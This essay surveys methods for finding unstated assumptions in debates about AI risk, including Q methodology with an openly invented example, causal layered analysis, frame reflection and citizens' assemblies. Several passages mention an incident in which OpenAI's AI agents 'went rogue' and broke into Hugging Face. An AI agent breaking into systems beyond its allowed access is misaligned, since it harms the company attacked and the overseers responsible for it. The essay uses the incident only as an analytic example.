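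Nobody seems to have published a Q study of catastrophic AI risk. The Q Conference (2026) programme lists 55 papers, and the titles of those on AI are about coursework, music, news and school governance. The following example is therefore invented. Four people each sort nine statements and must use the scores −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Squared difference, Ana and Ben | Cleo | Dan |
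|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could escape human control | 2 | −2 | 16 | 2 | −1 |
| Companies will use AI to gain too much power | 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| AI will destroy more jobs than it creates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI will remain a tool without goals of its own | −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Regulating AI will do more harm than good | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Criminals will use AI to build weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
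| AI will treat some groups unfairly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A safe AI does what its developers intend | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Society will adjust to AI without much trouble | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The squared differences between Ana's and Ben's scores add up to 26, so their correlation is 1 − 26/24, or about −0.08. The 24 is the sum of both people's squared scores, because the grid makes each person's scores average zero and their squares add up to 12. The correlation would be 1 if the two sorts were identical, and −1 if one were the exact reverse of the other, since the squared differences would then add up to 48. Ana and Ben gave four statements the same score, but their correlation is close to zero, mostly because they disagree so strongly about whether AI could escape control.

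### From correlations to groups

The same calculation gives 0.92 for Ana and Cleo and 0.83 for Ben and Dan. The other pairs all fall between −0.33 and 0.17. The two groups are easy to see here, but 56 people would make 1,540 pairs, so researchers use factor analysis to find the groups. In most surveys, factor analysis groups questions that people answer in similar ways, but in Q methodology it groups people who give similar responses.

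The software looks for a small number of imaginary sorts, called *factors*, that account for as much of the pattern of correlations as possible. A person's *loading* on a factor is the correlation between her sort and the imaginary one. The average of Ana's and Cleo's sorts can serve as a rough stand-in for a factor. Their sorts each correlate with it at 0.98, Dan's at 0.04 and Ben's at −0.21, so it represents the two women's view and neither of the men's. Real studies weight the average towards the people who fit the factor best. *From polarity to plurality*, a study of opinions about COVID-19, describes how researchers interpret this composite sort alongside what participants said about their choices.

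Some people don't fit any group. In *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (2019), a person fit a group only if their loading on it was statistically significant and its square exceeded the sum of the squares of their other loadings. The four groups had 12, 8, 6 and 4 members, and 7 of the 37 participants fit none.

The researcher also has some freedom in how to rotate the factors, which changes each person's loadings but not how well the factors together fit the data. *Patterns of Sociotechnical Design Preferences of Chatbots for Intergenerational Collaborative Innovation* (2022) notes that many Q researchers rotate factors by hand, using their own judgement, until the solution is interesting and interpretable. Two researchers with the same sorts could therefore report somewhat different groups. Neither could estimate how common each group is in the population,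 because Q researchers choose participants for variety.

### What everyone ranks alike

The statement about safe AI is the most likely to reveal a shared frame, because all four people gave it a 1 even though Ana and Ben disagree about nearly everything that matters to them. Q researchers call this a *consensus statement*. It may reflect the kind of assumption that Woodward and Hobbhahn shared when they argued about the word "rogue".

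A consensus statement is only a candidate for a shared assumption, though. The grid records relative positions, so a 1 means that Ana preferred this statement to most of the others, perhaps without much conviction. People can also give a statement the same score for different reasons. Ben might think that developers' intentions matter because developers are legally responsible, while Ana might think they matter because an AI with any other aim is dangerous. Finally, a consensus statement meets only the first condition of the three-part test for shared assumptions, which is that no participant disputes it.

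Studies vary in how much consensus they find. None of Moon and Shim's four groups saw AI as a complete substitute for human relationships. In *Patients’ Viewpoints on Using the Sehhaty Mobile Health Application*, a study of a Saudi health app, the two groups agreed on 14 statements. *Understanding Researchers’ AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context*, with 43 participants in Qatar, reports no consensus.

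Q methodology is better at checking a suspected assumption than at discovering one, because an assumption that is absent from the statements can't appear in the results. None of the nine statements is about who may authorise the building of a dangerous AI, so if all four people think that companies need nobody's permission, factor analysis won't reveal it. The researcher can add a statement about permission, but only after thinking of the assumption.

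Researchers are most likely to discover something new earlier, when they collect statements. Moon and Shim took more than half of their statements from students, who could raise points the literature had missed. But when they shortened the list, they and a third reviewer judged each statement partly by its relevance to their theory, which could easily have excluded unusual remarks. For a study of AI risk, a researcher could interview people who reject the whole debate and guarantee a few of their statements a place in the final list. Asking a language model for statements would be quicker, but it would probably return what people have written most often about AI risk. Q researchers are now discussing this, and three papers at the 2026 conference deal with AI and the concourse.

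### Looking for the story underneath

*Causal Layered Analysis* starts from a text or a news event. Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist who studies how people imagine the future, set out the method in 1998. The analyst describes an issue at four layers, from the most visible to the least, then replaces the deepest layer and works back up through the others. The table applies the method to the Hugging Face incident.

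| Layer | What it contains | The usual story | With a different myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | Headlines and figures that people repeat | An AI agent went rogue | A company's software broke into another company |
| Social causes | Economic, political and technical explanations | Isolation was weak, and abilities grew faster than safety research | No law made the company pay for the damage |
| Worldview | Beliefs that make those explanations seem natural | Intelligence is a force that people must contain | Owners answer for what they own |
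| Myth or metaphor | The images and old stories beneath the worldview | Frankenstein's monster | A dog that bites the neighbour |

The method is good for producing alternatives. Anyone who starts by comparing AI to a dog will soon think of insurance, which few people will think of if they start with Frankenstein's monster. Workshop groups can do the exercise in an afternoon without knowing any statistics.

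Causal layered analysis provides weak evidence of what people assume. It has no rule for choosing between Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, and the two stories suggest different faults. Frankenstein abandons his creature, while the apprentice uses a spell he doesn't know how to stop. The word "causal" is also misleading, since linking a myth to a headline doesn't show that the myth influenced the person who wrote it. A cautious researcher could have several groups analyse the same articles separately. If they kept arriving at the same myth, it would be less likely to come from one group's imagination, though they might agree only because they had all seen the same films.

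### Comparing what people say with what they do

In *Frame Reflection* (1994), Donald Schön and Martin Rein argued that no amount of evidence can settle some policy disputes because the two sides' frames determine which facts count as evidence. They distinguished *rhetorical frames*, which people use to persuade, from *action frames*, which shape what an organisation does. The difference matters because an organisation's budgets, rules and routines can rest on a premise that never appears in its speeches.

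In frame reflection, an analyst first works out each side's frame from its decisions as well as its words. The parties then consider how their own frames contribute to the dispute, and try to design a policy together. When the policy has unexpected results, they revise it and sometimes their frames too. Schön and Rein studied cases in which the parties had to keep dealing with one another, such as homelessness policy in Massachusetts.

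An organisation's routines can suggest assumptions that its staff have not stated, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI ran its internal tests without the safeguards it gives to customers. This makes sense if danger begins when a product reaches the public, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor have defended openly. OpenAI's staff may never have stated this assumption or even believed it. They may instead have left the safeguards off to save time, or to see what the models could do without them. An interviewer could ask them why they did it.

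Frame reflection requires participants to trust each other enough to admit that they might be part of the problem. A company answering 16 questions from a senator will hesitate to do this, since its lawyers will also read the answers. The more powerful side may also have no reason to take part if the present arrangement suits it. Even willing opponents can reflect only on what the exercise covers. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk, for example, asked participants mainly for probabilities.

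### How one insider came to see his field's assumptions

Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) described that change in a chapter about trying to reform AI. He had arrived at graduate school knowing little besides mathematics and computing, and for years he couldn't come up with an original idea. Each topic he tried led him back to an already published solution. Other fields didn't help, because he read every text as a description of a mechanism, and philosophy that didn't describe one seemed hopelessly vague to him.

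AI researchers at the time thought of action as *planning*, in which the mind lists steps and the body carries them out. Agre wanted real examples, so he kept a notebook of small episodes from his own day, written in as much detail as he could remember. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, named the patterns he noticed. A "hassle", for example, was a small recurring problem in a routine, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. Once he had named hassles, he noticed them everywhere, and writing them out raised questions he hadn't been looking for. After a couple of years, his account of daily life no longer matched the theory of planning.

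Agre then turned to the field's critics, who led him to philosophers and sociologists. He made progress when he stopped translating these writers' ideas into mechanisms and learnt their language on its own terms. Michel Foucault also gave him the useful idea of asking whether two opposed schools of thought might be parts of one larger system. Agre applied it to the behaviourists, who refused to talk about the mind, and the cognitive psychologists who displaced them. The approach resembles Bourdieu's point that a quarrel hides common ground, and it would help anyone reading LeCun and Yampolskiy.

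Agre's best explanation of why insiders miss assumptions is that their technical terms also have everyday meanings. "Planning" had a narrow technical sense, a data structure that works much like a computer program, and a broad everyday sense that covered any orderly behaviour. When a critic denied that people plan in the narrow sense, AI researchers thought he was denying that human behaviour has any order, which was absurd. The word "goal" may work similarly today. When MIRI equates long-term problem-solving with pursuing a goal, a critic can fairly ask whether "goal" has become so broad that nobody could deny the claim. MIRI could answer that its argument needs only the broad sense, and the two sides would then at least be discussing the same claim.

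Seeing an assumption didn't free Agre from it. He wrote a program, RA, that reconsidered its situation from moment to moment instead of following a plan, and Chapman wrote another, Pengi, that played a video game in the same spirit. A few years later Agre noticed that both programs looked down on their worlds from above, as if they had no bodies and no particular location. He had inherited that view from the methods he was trying to replace. He gave four reasons why alternatives are hard to build:

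- It is difficult to become aware of all the assumptions beneath a practice.
- A new intuition is hard to turn into a working technique.
- Colleagues can redescribe the new technique in the old terms and conclude that it is nothing new.
- A new technique needs other techniques around it, and borrowing the old ones tends to bring back the old assumptions.

Agre called his remedy a *critical technical practice*, in which people keep building systems while examining the ideas they build with. He advised a researcher who suspects that an assumption is wrong to predict what trouble it will cause in practice and then look for that trouble. If she finds it, she treats it as a clue and rethinks the design. If she doesn't, she asks why people have overlooked it, for instance because vague wording or the design of an experiment hides it. This last step is dangerous because sometimes the trouble isn't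 there, and a method that never allows for this can't show the critic that she was wrong.

Agre's story is a memoir written long afterward, as he acknowledged, and the AI he described was built on logic and explicit rules rather than today's neural networks. His account can't show that notebooks would work for others. He also had unusual freedom, because years of funding from a foundation close to the military let him read whatever he liked. But unlike interviewers, he could check each assumption against what he himself had been doing. Others have since taken up the idea. Mateas, in *Michael Mateas responds*, describes AI-based art as one form of critical technical practice, including a machine that makes ideologically biased documentaries in response to its audience. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reconstructs Agre's view of AI as philosophy in mathematical form, shaped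 by metaphors that could have been different.

### The analyst has a frame too

All of these methods depend on somebody's judgement about what another person left unsaid. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is unusually open about this. The main coder, who spent a summer reading thousands of survey answers, says that subjective judgement shaped the categories, but argues that knowing the debate helped the team notice things an automated system might miss. Both claims are probably true. But the article presents its result, that existential risk was not among researchers' top ten concerns, as a correction to media hype, so readers may wonder how someone alarmed about existential risk would have coded the same answers.

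A missing premise is especially easy to get wrong because several premises can complete the same argument. Suppose a guest on a podcast says, "Their agents broke into another company, so they shouldn't release the model." She may be assuming that the agents would do it again, which makes the AI the danger, or that a company that behaves so badly has lost the right to sell its products, which makes the company the danger. Since either premise completes her argument, the analyst will tend to supply whichever seems more natural to him.

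A language model has the same problem. It learnt from text what usually follows from what, and if most of that text treats AI as the danger, the model may supply the premise about the agents. In the podcast study, the models filled gaps on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, and found at least one implicit premise behind 76 percent of conclusions. Koçak and colleagues used models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that all have a stake in how people see AI risk. That is a reason to check the models for bias, though it doesn't show that they were biased.

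Using three models is only a limited safeguard. On existential risk, all three agreed in 86.4 percent of cases on whether two conclusions were really opposed. They had classed 82 percent of the pairs as opposed, and three raters guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed only about 56 percent of the time. However, the third model saw the other two's answers before deciding, so its agreement is not independent evidence. On the harder task of finding where two arguments clash, the first two models both found the conflict in 74.2 percent of cases but agreed on its exact location in only 59.9 percent. The models may also make the same mistakes, because they learnt from much of the same text.

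Researchers could test how well a model guesses unstated premises by deleting a premise that a speaker did state, asking the model to fill the gap, and comparing its answer with the original. If the model kept replacing premises about companies with premises about machines, that would clearly show a bias. The test is imperfect because the premises people state may differ from those they leave out.

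### Three safeguards

Two coders should read the same material independently and record their decisions before comparing them. In the podcast study, two doctoral students each extracted arguments from 30 summaries before seeing what the models had found. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of the models' 109 arguments, and they reported that the models had missed some arguments. The researchers then improved the system, and in June 2026 the students accepted nearly all of its output. But they were checking the same 30 summaries, and new ones would have been a harder test. The students also couldn't notice anything missing from the summaries, which models had written.

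Coders should report how often they disagreed. Moon and Shim's reviewers worked separately but settled their differences by discussion and calculated no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell which statements they disagreed on. Coders may also agree because they share the same training, as Fleck would have expected.

Researchers can describe a suspected assumption to participants and ask whether they hold it. Participants may accept it, reject it, or say they have never thought about it, and the last answer is the best sign of a real background assumption. To guard against polite agreement, researchers could present the assumption to half of the participants and its opposite to the other half. If both halves agree with what they hear, their answers are very weak evidence of what they believe. Researchers can do this check only once per person, because people who have discussed an assumption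 no longer take it for granted in the same way.

A research team could include analysts with opposing views, such as one who expects AI to remain a tool and another who expects it to become an agent. Before seeing the material, each would write down the assumptions she expects to find, and the team would later publish the cases they couldn't agree on. This works only for assumptions that divide them. If both think the main question about AI is how dangerous it is, neither will notice when a speaker takes that for granted. The team would also need someone who prefers a different question, such as whom the technology should serve, and who has an equal say in what counts as a finding.

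## Does public deliberation produce new framings or keep to the organisers' own?

A research team looking for people who prefer a different question could try public deliberation, in which people chosen by lot spend several days questioning experts and talking with one another, then say what should happen. Supporters hope that citizens with no stake in an old dispute will see past it. But the organisers invite the participants, fund the meeting and define its topic, and these choices can settle the frame before anyone arrives.

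### From the invitation to the report

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls are all versions of it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes letting mini-publics decide how companies may use people's data, notes that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government. Most follow roughly the same steps:

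1. The organisers choose a question and send invitations to a random sample of people.
2. Those who volunteer enter a lottery, which the organisers weight so that the winners match the population in age, sex, education and so on.
3. The members read a briefing and question experts.
4. They discuss the issue in small groups, with a facilitator.
5. They draft recommendations and vote on them, and the body that commissioned the exercise replies.

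The lottery corrects only for traits that the organisers measure. Suppose half of a country is worried about AI, and 6 percent of the worried people accept the invitation but only 2 percent of the rest do. Three-quarters of the volunteers will then be worried, and balancing them by age and sex may not change that. Organisers can ask about attitudes on the entry form, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020, but only about attitudes they have thought of. People who find the question itself misguided are probably the least likely to volunteer.

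Organisers' framing enters most obviously through the question they ask. "How should the government keep advanced AI under control?" assumes that companies will build it, while "What, if anything, should companies be free to build?" leaves that open. The choice of experts can also narrow the discussion, though less obviously. A panel that hears Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun hears both sides of an argument about catastrophe, and may conclude that catastrophe is the only issue. Drafting narrows the discussion further, because facilitators merge similar ideas to keep the list short and can easily lose a remark that resembles no other.

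*From Clicks to Consensus* cites research which found that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing. An experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, published in 2003, suggests when this is true. They gave people articles that presented a campaign-finance law either as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit special interests, and the articles moved opinions in different directions. The effect disappeared among people who then talked with readers of the other article, but survived among those who talked only with readers of the same one. A mini-public whose members have all read one briefing is closer to the same-article groups, unless the members bring rival frames of their own.

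### Concerns that come back as perceptions of risk

The sociologist Brian Wynne (2006) argued in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* that the problem goes deeper than the choice of briefing, because institutions can hold a sincere dialogue with the public and still hear only what fits their own definition of the issue.

His oldest example is nuclear power in the 1970s. Officials defined its risk as deaths from the radiation that power stations routinely release. By that measure it was safer than driving a car, so they concluded that opponents had misperceived the risk. But many opponents disagreed with officials about what mattered. They were worried about waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons and civil liberties, or wanted to know how many more stations would follow the first.

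Social scientists call the officials' explanation a *deficit model*, because it traces opposition to something the public lacks, which at first was scientific knowledge. A House of Lords committee rejected that version in 2000, and Wynne thinks institutions then kept inventing replacements, in which the public lacked trust, an understanding of how science works, or an appreciation of the benefits. Robert May, the government's chief scientific adviser, complained that people had come to expect a life without risk. Wynne replied that studies using open questions had found nearly the opposite. People took it for granted that new technologies would surprise the scientists. They wanted officials to admit this, plan for surprises, and let others debate what the technology was for. Typically they didn't want to stop the technology.

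That last request was rarely considered. In 2004 the British government promised to hold public debates early in a technology's development, covering its "ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts". Citizens could raise concerns about the technology, but the plan did not include discussing why anyone wanted it.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a woman tells a panel that she doesn't want one company to own the software her children learn from, an official can write down "concerned about risks to children". The note is accurate, but it leaves out her objection to one company owning the software.

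Wynne's argument shares a weakness with Bourdieu's account of doxa, because he can treat an institution's denial as further evidence for his claim. He also declines to say what a better institution would look like. The claim is easier to check in particular cases, by comparing what people said with what officials wrote down and did.

### Opening up and closing down

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, offered a way to make that comparison. His paper *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008) distinguishes exercises by their effect on the wider debate. Some close down a question by giving the decision-maker a single recommended answer, while others open it up by setting out several defensible answers and the assumptions on which each depends. Exercises with citizens or experts can do either, so inviting the public doesn't by itself widen a debate.

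In the late 1990s Stirling and Sue Mayer tried an opening-up method on twelve senior people involved in advising the British government about genetically modified (GM) crops. Each judged the same six ways of farming, ranging from organic methods to GM crops under voluntary controls. The researchers published a separate chart for each person instead of an average. The charts differed starkly, although the official advisory committees usually issued a single recommendation.

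Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, warned that public engagement aimed at consensus can close a question as firmly as a narrow risk assessment. He contrasted questions such as "how fast?" and "who leads?", which take a technology's direction for granted, with "which way?", "who says?" and "why?". Most of the 2026 argument about pacing AI is about "how fast?". A citizens' assembly on pacing might give excellent advice about speed without ever discussing whether its members want AI to develop in that direction.

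Governments eventually have to settle questions, since a minister must either license a crop or refuse to. Stirling accepts this, but he wants ministers to acknowledge that the decision is political rather than present it as the only conclusion that science or the public allowed.

### Britain argues about crops

In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate about whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Malcolm Grant, who chaired its independent steering board, says in the Open University's *GM* that ordinary consultation tends to be "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise", and that the board wanted something better.

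The official objective still framed the debate around a product that some companies hoped to sell, rather than, for instance, what the countryside should look like in thirty years. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the objective as promoting debate "against the background of the possible commercial production of GM crops in the UK". The board widened this frame a little by holding workshops beforehand, mostly with people who had taken no active part in the GM dispute. According to the Open University, participants raised choice, information, uncertainty and trust, and the workshops helped to shape the questions on the debate's website.

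At least 8,000 people then attended more than 600 meetings, Coghlan reported in New Scientist's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*. More than half of those who took part said that Britain should never introduce GM crops, and only 2 percent would happily eat GM food, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a press report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. These figures exaggerate public hostility because anyone could attend *GM Nation?*, unlike a mini-public, and people with strong views had more reason to. A national survey by members of the official evaluation team found that about a third of people opposed GM food, while many had no firm view.

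The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that the first of the board's seven messages was that people were uneasy, and not only about whether the food was safe. They also raised wider social and political issues, and many distrusted both the government and the companies involved. So the debate produced concerns outside its brief.

*On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), written by the debate's official evaluators, records the government's pledge to take lay views into account. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, said there was no scientific case for a general ban on GM crops and that the government would judge each crop separately. She approved one variety of maize, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in field trials. Bayer,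 which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks.

This is a clear example of Wynne's argument. People had talked about who controls the food supply, and the main answer they received was about weeds and insects in particular fields. But the government had a fair defence. European law at the time let a country refuse an approved crop only on grounds of safety, so distrust of the crop's owner was not a legal reason. In 2015 the European Union changed its rules so that countries could refuse GM crops for other reasons, including social and economic ones. Before that, a minister could not act on the public's wider framing, and a debate held over one summer could not have changed the law.

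GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that a committee of MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed" because the government had given it too little money and time.

### Three exercises on AI

Organisers of public deliberation on AI have mostly been campaigners, universities and companies. In November 2023 Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, ran the People's Panel on AI in London. It took place during the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. The same autumn Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. In late 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and several technology companies, including Meta and Cohere, held a deliberative poll on AI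 agents.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Could participants change it? | Anything outside the brief? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel | Connected by Data | The brief was so broad that they hardly needed to | Not outside the panel's brief, but well outside the Summit's | A chapter in the AI Fringe's report, and later talks about policy |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | They could add statements, but only rules for a chatbot | Organisers removed statements they judged irrelevant | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude |
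| Stanford's poll | The lab and its partners | No, since a deliberative poll asks everyone to rate the same proposals | Only in the discussions, because the poll reports ratings | Advice that the companies are free to ignore |

The People's Panel had the most freedom. *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), by Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that facilitated the panel, describes a plan for 12 members of the public, chosen by lot, to attend the Fringe's events and then give their verdict on AI, with recommendations to government, industry and others. The Summit itself concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of poorer countries. The second was a British system of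 AI governance built around citizens.

Both recommendations are about who should decide, a question neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy addressed. But the organiser exists to argue that ordinary people should have more say over data, and after it hosted them for a week, the members concluded that ordinary people should have more say over AI. They may well have reached this view themselves, since people who have just enjoyed being consulted often recommend more consultation. The panel did move beyond the government's framing, but it is much harder to show that its conclusions were independent of the organiser's.

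The briefing also shaped members' views. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* describes how members learnt that an AI system is a model trained on selected data and not the equivalent of a human agent or brain. They became more hopeful and came to see AI as "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield". This is the tool view from Field's survey, which many safety researchers reject. In 2023 it was a reasonable description of the chatbots people knew. A panel that met now, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would need to hear from somebody who disputes it.

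Twelve people are also too few to find rare framings reliably. If 5 percent of the population see AI in a particular way, a panel of 12 has only a 46 percent chance of including any of them, while an assembly of 100 has a chance of over 99 percent. Connected by Data (2024), which organised the panel, says it was still having "a ripple effect" on policy discussions the next spring, but this is the organiser's own judgement, and such influence is hard to measure.

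Collective Constitutional AI had the clearest result. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the organisers turned the most widely accepted statements into a second constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's, but it put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this work to Claude's constitution.

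So the public added something the company had missed, and the company used it, but the addition was still a rule for a chatbot. Someone who thought a private firm shouldn't be writing constitutions at all could only have said so in a statement that a moderator could fairly have rejected as irrelevant.

### What survives a search for agreement

Collective Constitutional AI chose statements using a measure from Polis, an online discussion tool. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares. With two groups, a statement that 80 percent of each accept scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A statement accepted by 95 percent of the first group but only 30 percent of the second scores 0.29. This is a sensible way to stop a majority from outvoting everyone else. But a new framing usually starts with a few supporters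 in every group. If 20 percent of each group accept it, it scores only 0.04 and is dropped.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that writes its own statements. They described it in *Science* in 2024 and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned argument. Each member of a small group writes a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

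More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the British population and found similar results.

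They also checked whether minority views were represented, by converting opinions and statements into numbers that encode their meaning and measuring how close those numbers were. Successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. This answers the simplest worry, that such a system would only record what most people think.

It is less reassuring about minority *framings*. If someone opposes votes at 16, the statement can include their objection as a caveat, for example that schools should teach politics first. Someone who says the voting age doesn't matter because money decides elections is rejecting the question itself. A draft could include that view, but the other members would probably rank it below a draft that stuck to the subject. The method favours what most members find acceptable, which seldom includes a remark that changes the subject.

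### Agents that argue on people's behalf

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. A *pluralistic agent* interviews a person about an issue and then represents her in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI drafts the policy. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, reasons that agents could take part in far more discussions than people have time for, including those that are technical or involve confidential information.

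The first task was open-ended. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Some of the ideas were inventive, such as whistleblower protection for an agent that reports another agent's bad behaviour. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, which can happen when rules are worded generally enough to satisfy nearly everyone.

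The researchers wanted real disagreement, so they replaced the open task with a budget. Agents had to divide a fund among four fixed priorities. On AI and privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The study measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to her own. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If she wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

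Suppose a participant thinks all four priorities are wrong and would rather spend the money on breaking up large technology companies. The task doesn't offer that option, so he gives each priority 25. If the group does the same, he scores 100, which counts as getting exactly what he wanted.

In 5,947 further discussions among agents, the researchers varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence if their simulated owners told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 were the most influential and those based on Mistral Large the least. A minority view might therefore fare well or badly for reasons unrelated to its merits. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted back towards the model's own leanings as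 a debate went on, which would disadvantage people with unusual views.

Finally, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and took their place, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. The headline finding, based on a questionnaire after each process, is that sending an agent recovered 68 percent of the satisfaction people lost when they left everything to one AI. The share was about 58 percent when people compared the three processes directly.

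Even in the first process, each person deliberated with machines rather than other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with a real citizens' assembly. Most participants said that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt "steamrolled". Participants revised their own budgets by 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 points when they took part themselves. If new framings come from being surprised by somebody else's remark, it matters whether the person or only their agent heard it. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

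### Questions with a way out

Organisers have good reason to set the question. In its 2020 principles for deliberative processes, the OECD recommended a clear task, linked to a defined public problem and phrased neutrally in plain language. Without one, members may spend their few days deciding what to discuss, and then produce advice too general to follow. Ministers learned little about one variety of maize from hearing that Britons were uneasy about GM crops. No single government can create the global governing body that the People's Panel proposed. The agents' swift agreement also suggests that an open task can hide disagreement as well as reveal it.

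This is a strong argument for giving an assembly a set question, but a weaker one for letting only the organisers write it. In German-speaking Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the subjects of citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations. Each assembly still gets a definite task, but it comes from citizens instead of officials. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests that AI tools could let many more citizens help to set an assembly's agenda. That would widen the choice of subjects, as long as the software didn't merge unusual suggestions into common ones.

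The wording of a question can also let participants reject its premise. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury of about 350 citizens under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds said it shouldn't under any circumstances. Many gave reasons that engineering couldn't address, including the opposition of Aboriginal communities and distrust of the government. The jury's report also set out the conditions under which the other third would have gone ahead. The government had favoured the idea but dropped it the following year, after the opposition party had also come out against it.

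That jury's advice was usable, and it preserved the minority's reasoning for readers. A minority report lets members begin from their own account of the problem, which a caveat in an agreed statement can't do. For AI, organisers could let any small group of members write one, and could publish the remarks that facilitators set aside as off the subject. They could also commission two briefings from people who disagree about what the question should be, so that members would meet rival frames in the way that Druckman and Nelson found effective.

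New framings from the public don't help if nobody responds to them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to what citizens tell them about AI. A government could promise to answer each recommendation in the participants' own terms, so that it couldn't answer a demand about ownership with a paragraph on safety.

Organisers could also measure their own influence directly by randomly dividing one pool of volunteers into several assemblies, then asking half the assemblies how to make advanced AI safe and the other half what AI should be for. If a recommendation appeared under only one question, the wording probably influenced it a good deal. If assemblies of both kinds kept raising a point that neither briefing had mentioned, it would be much more likely to have come from the members themselves.
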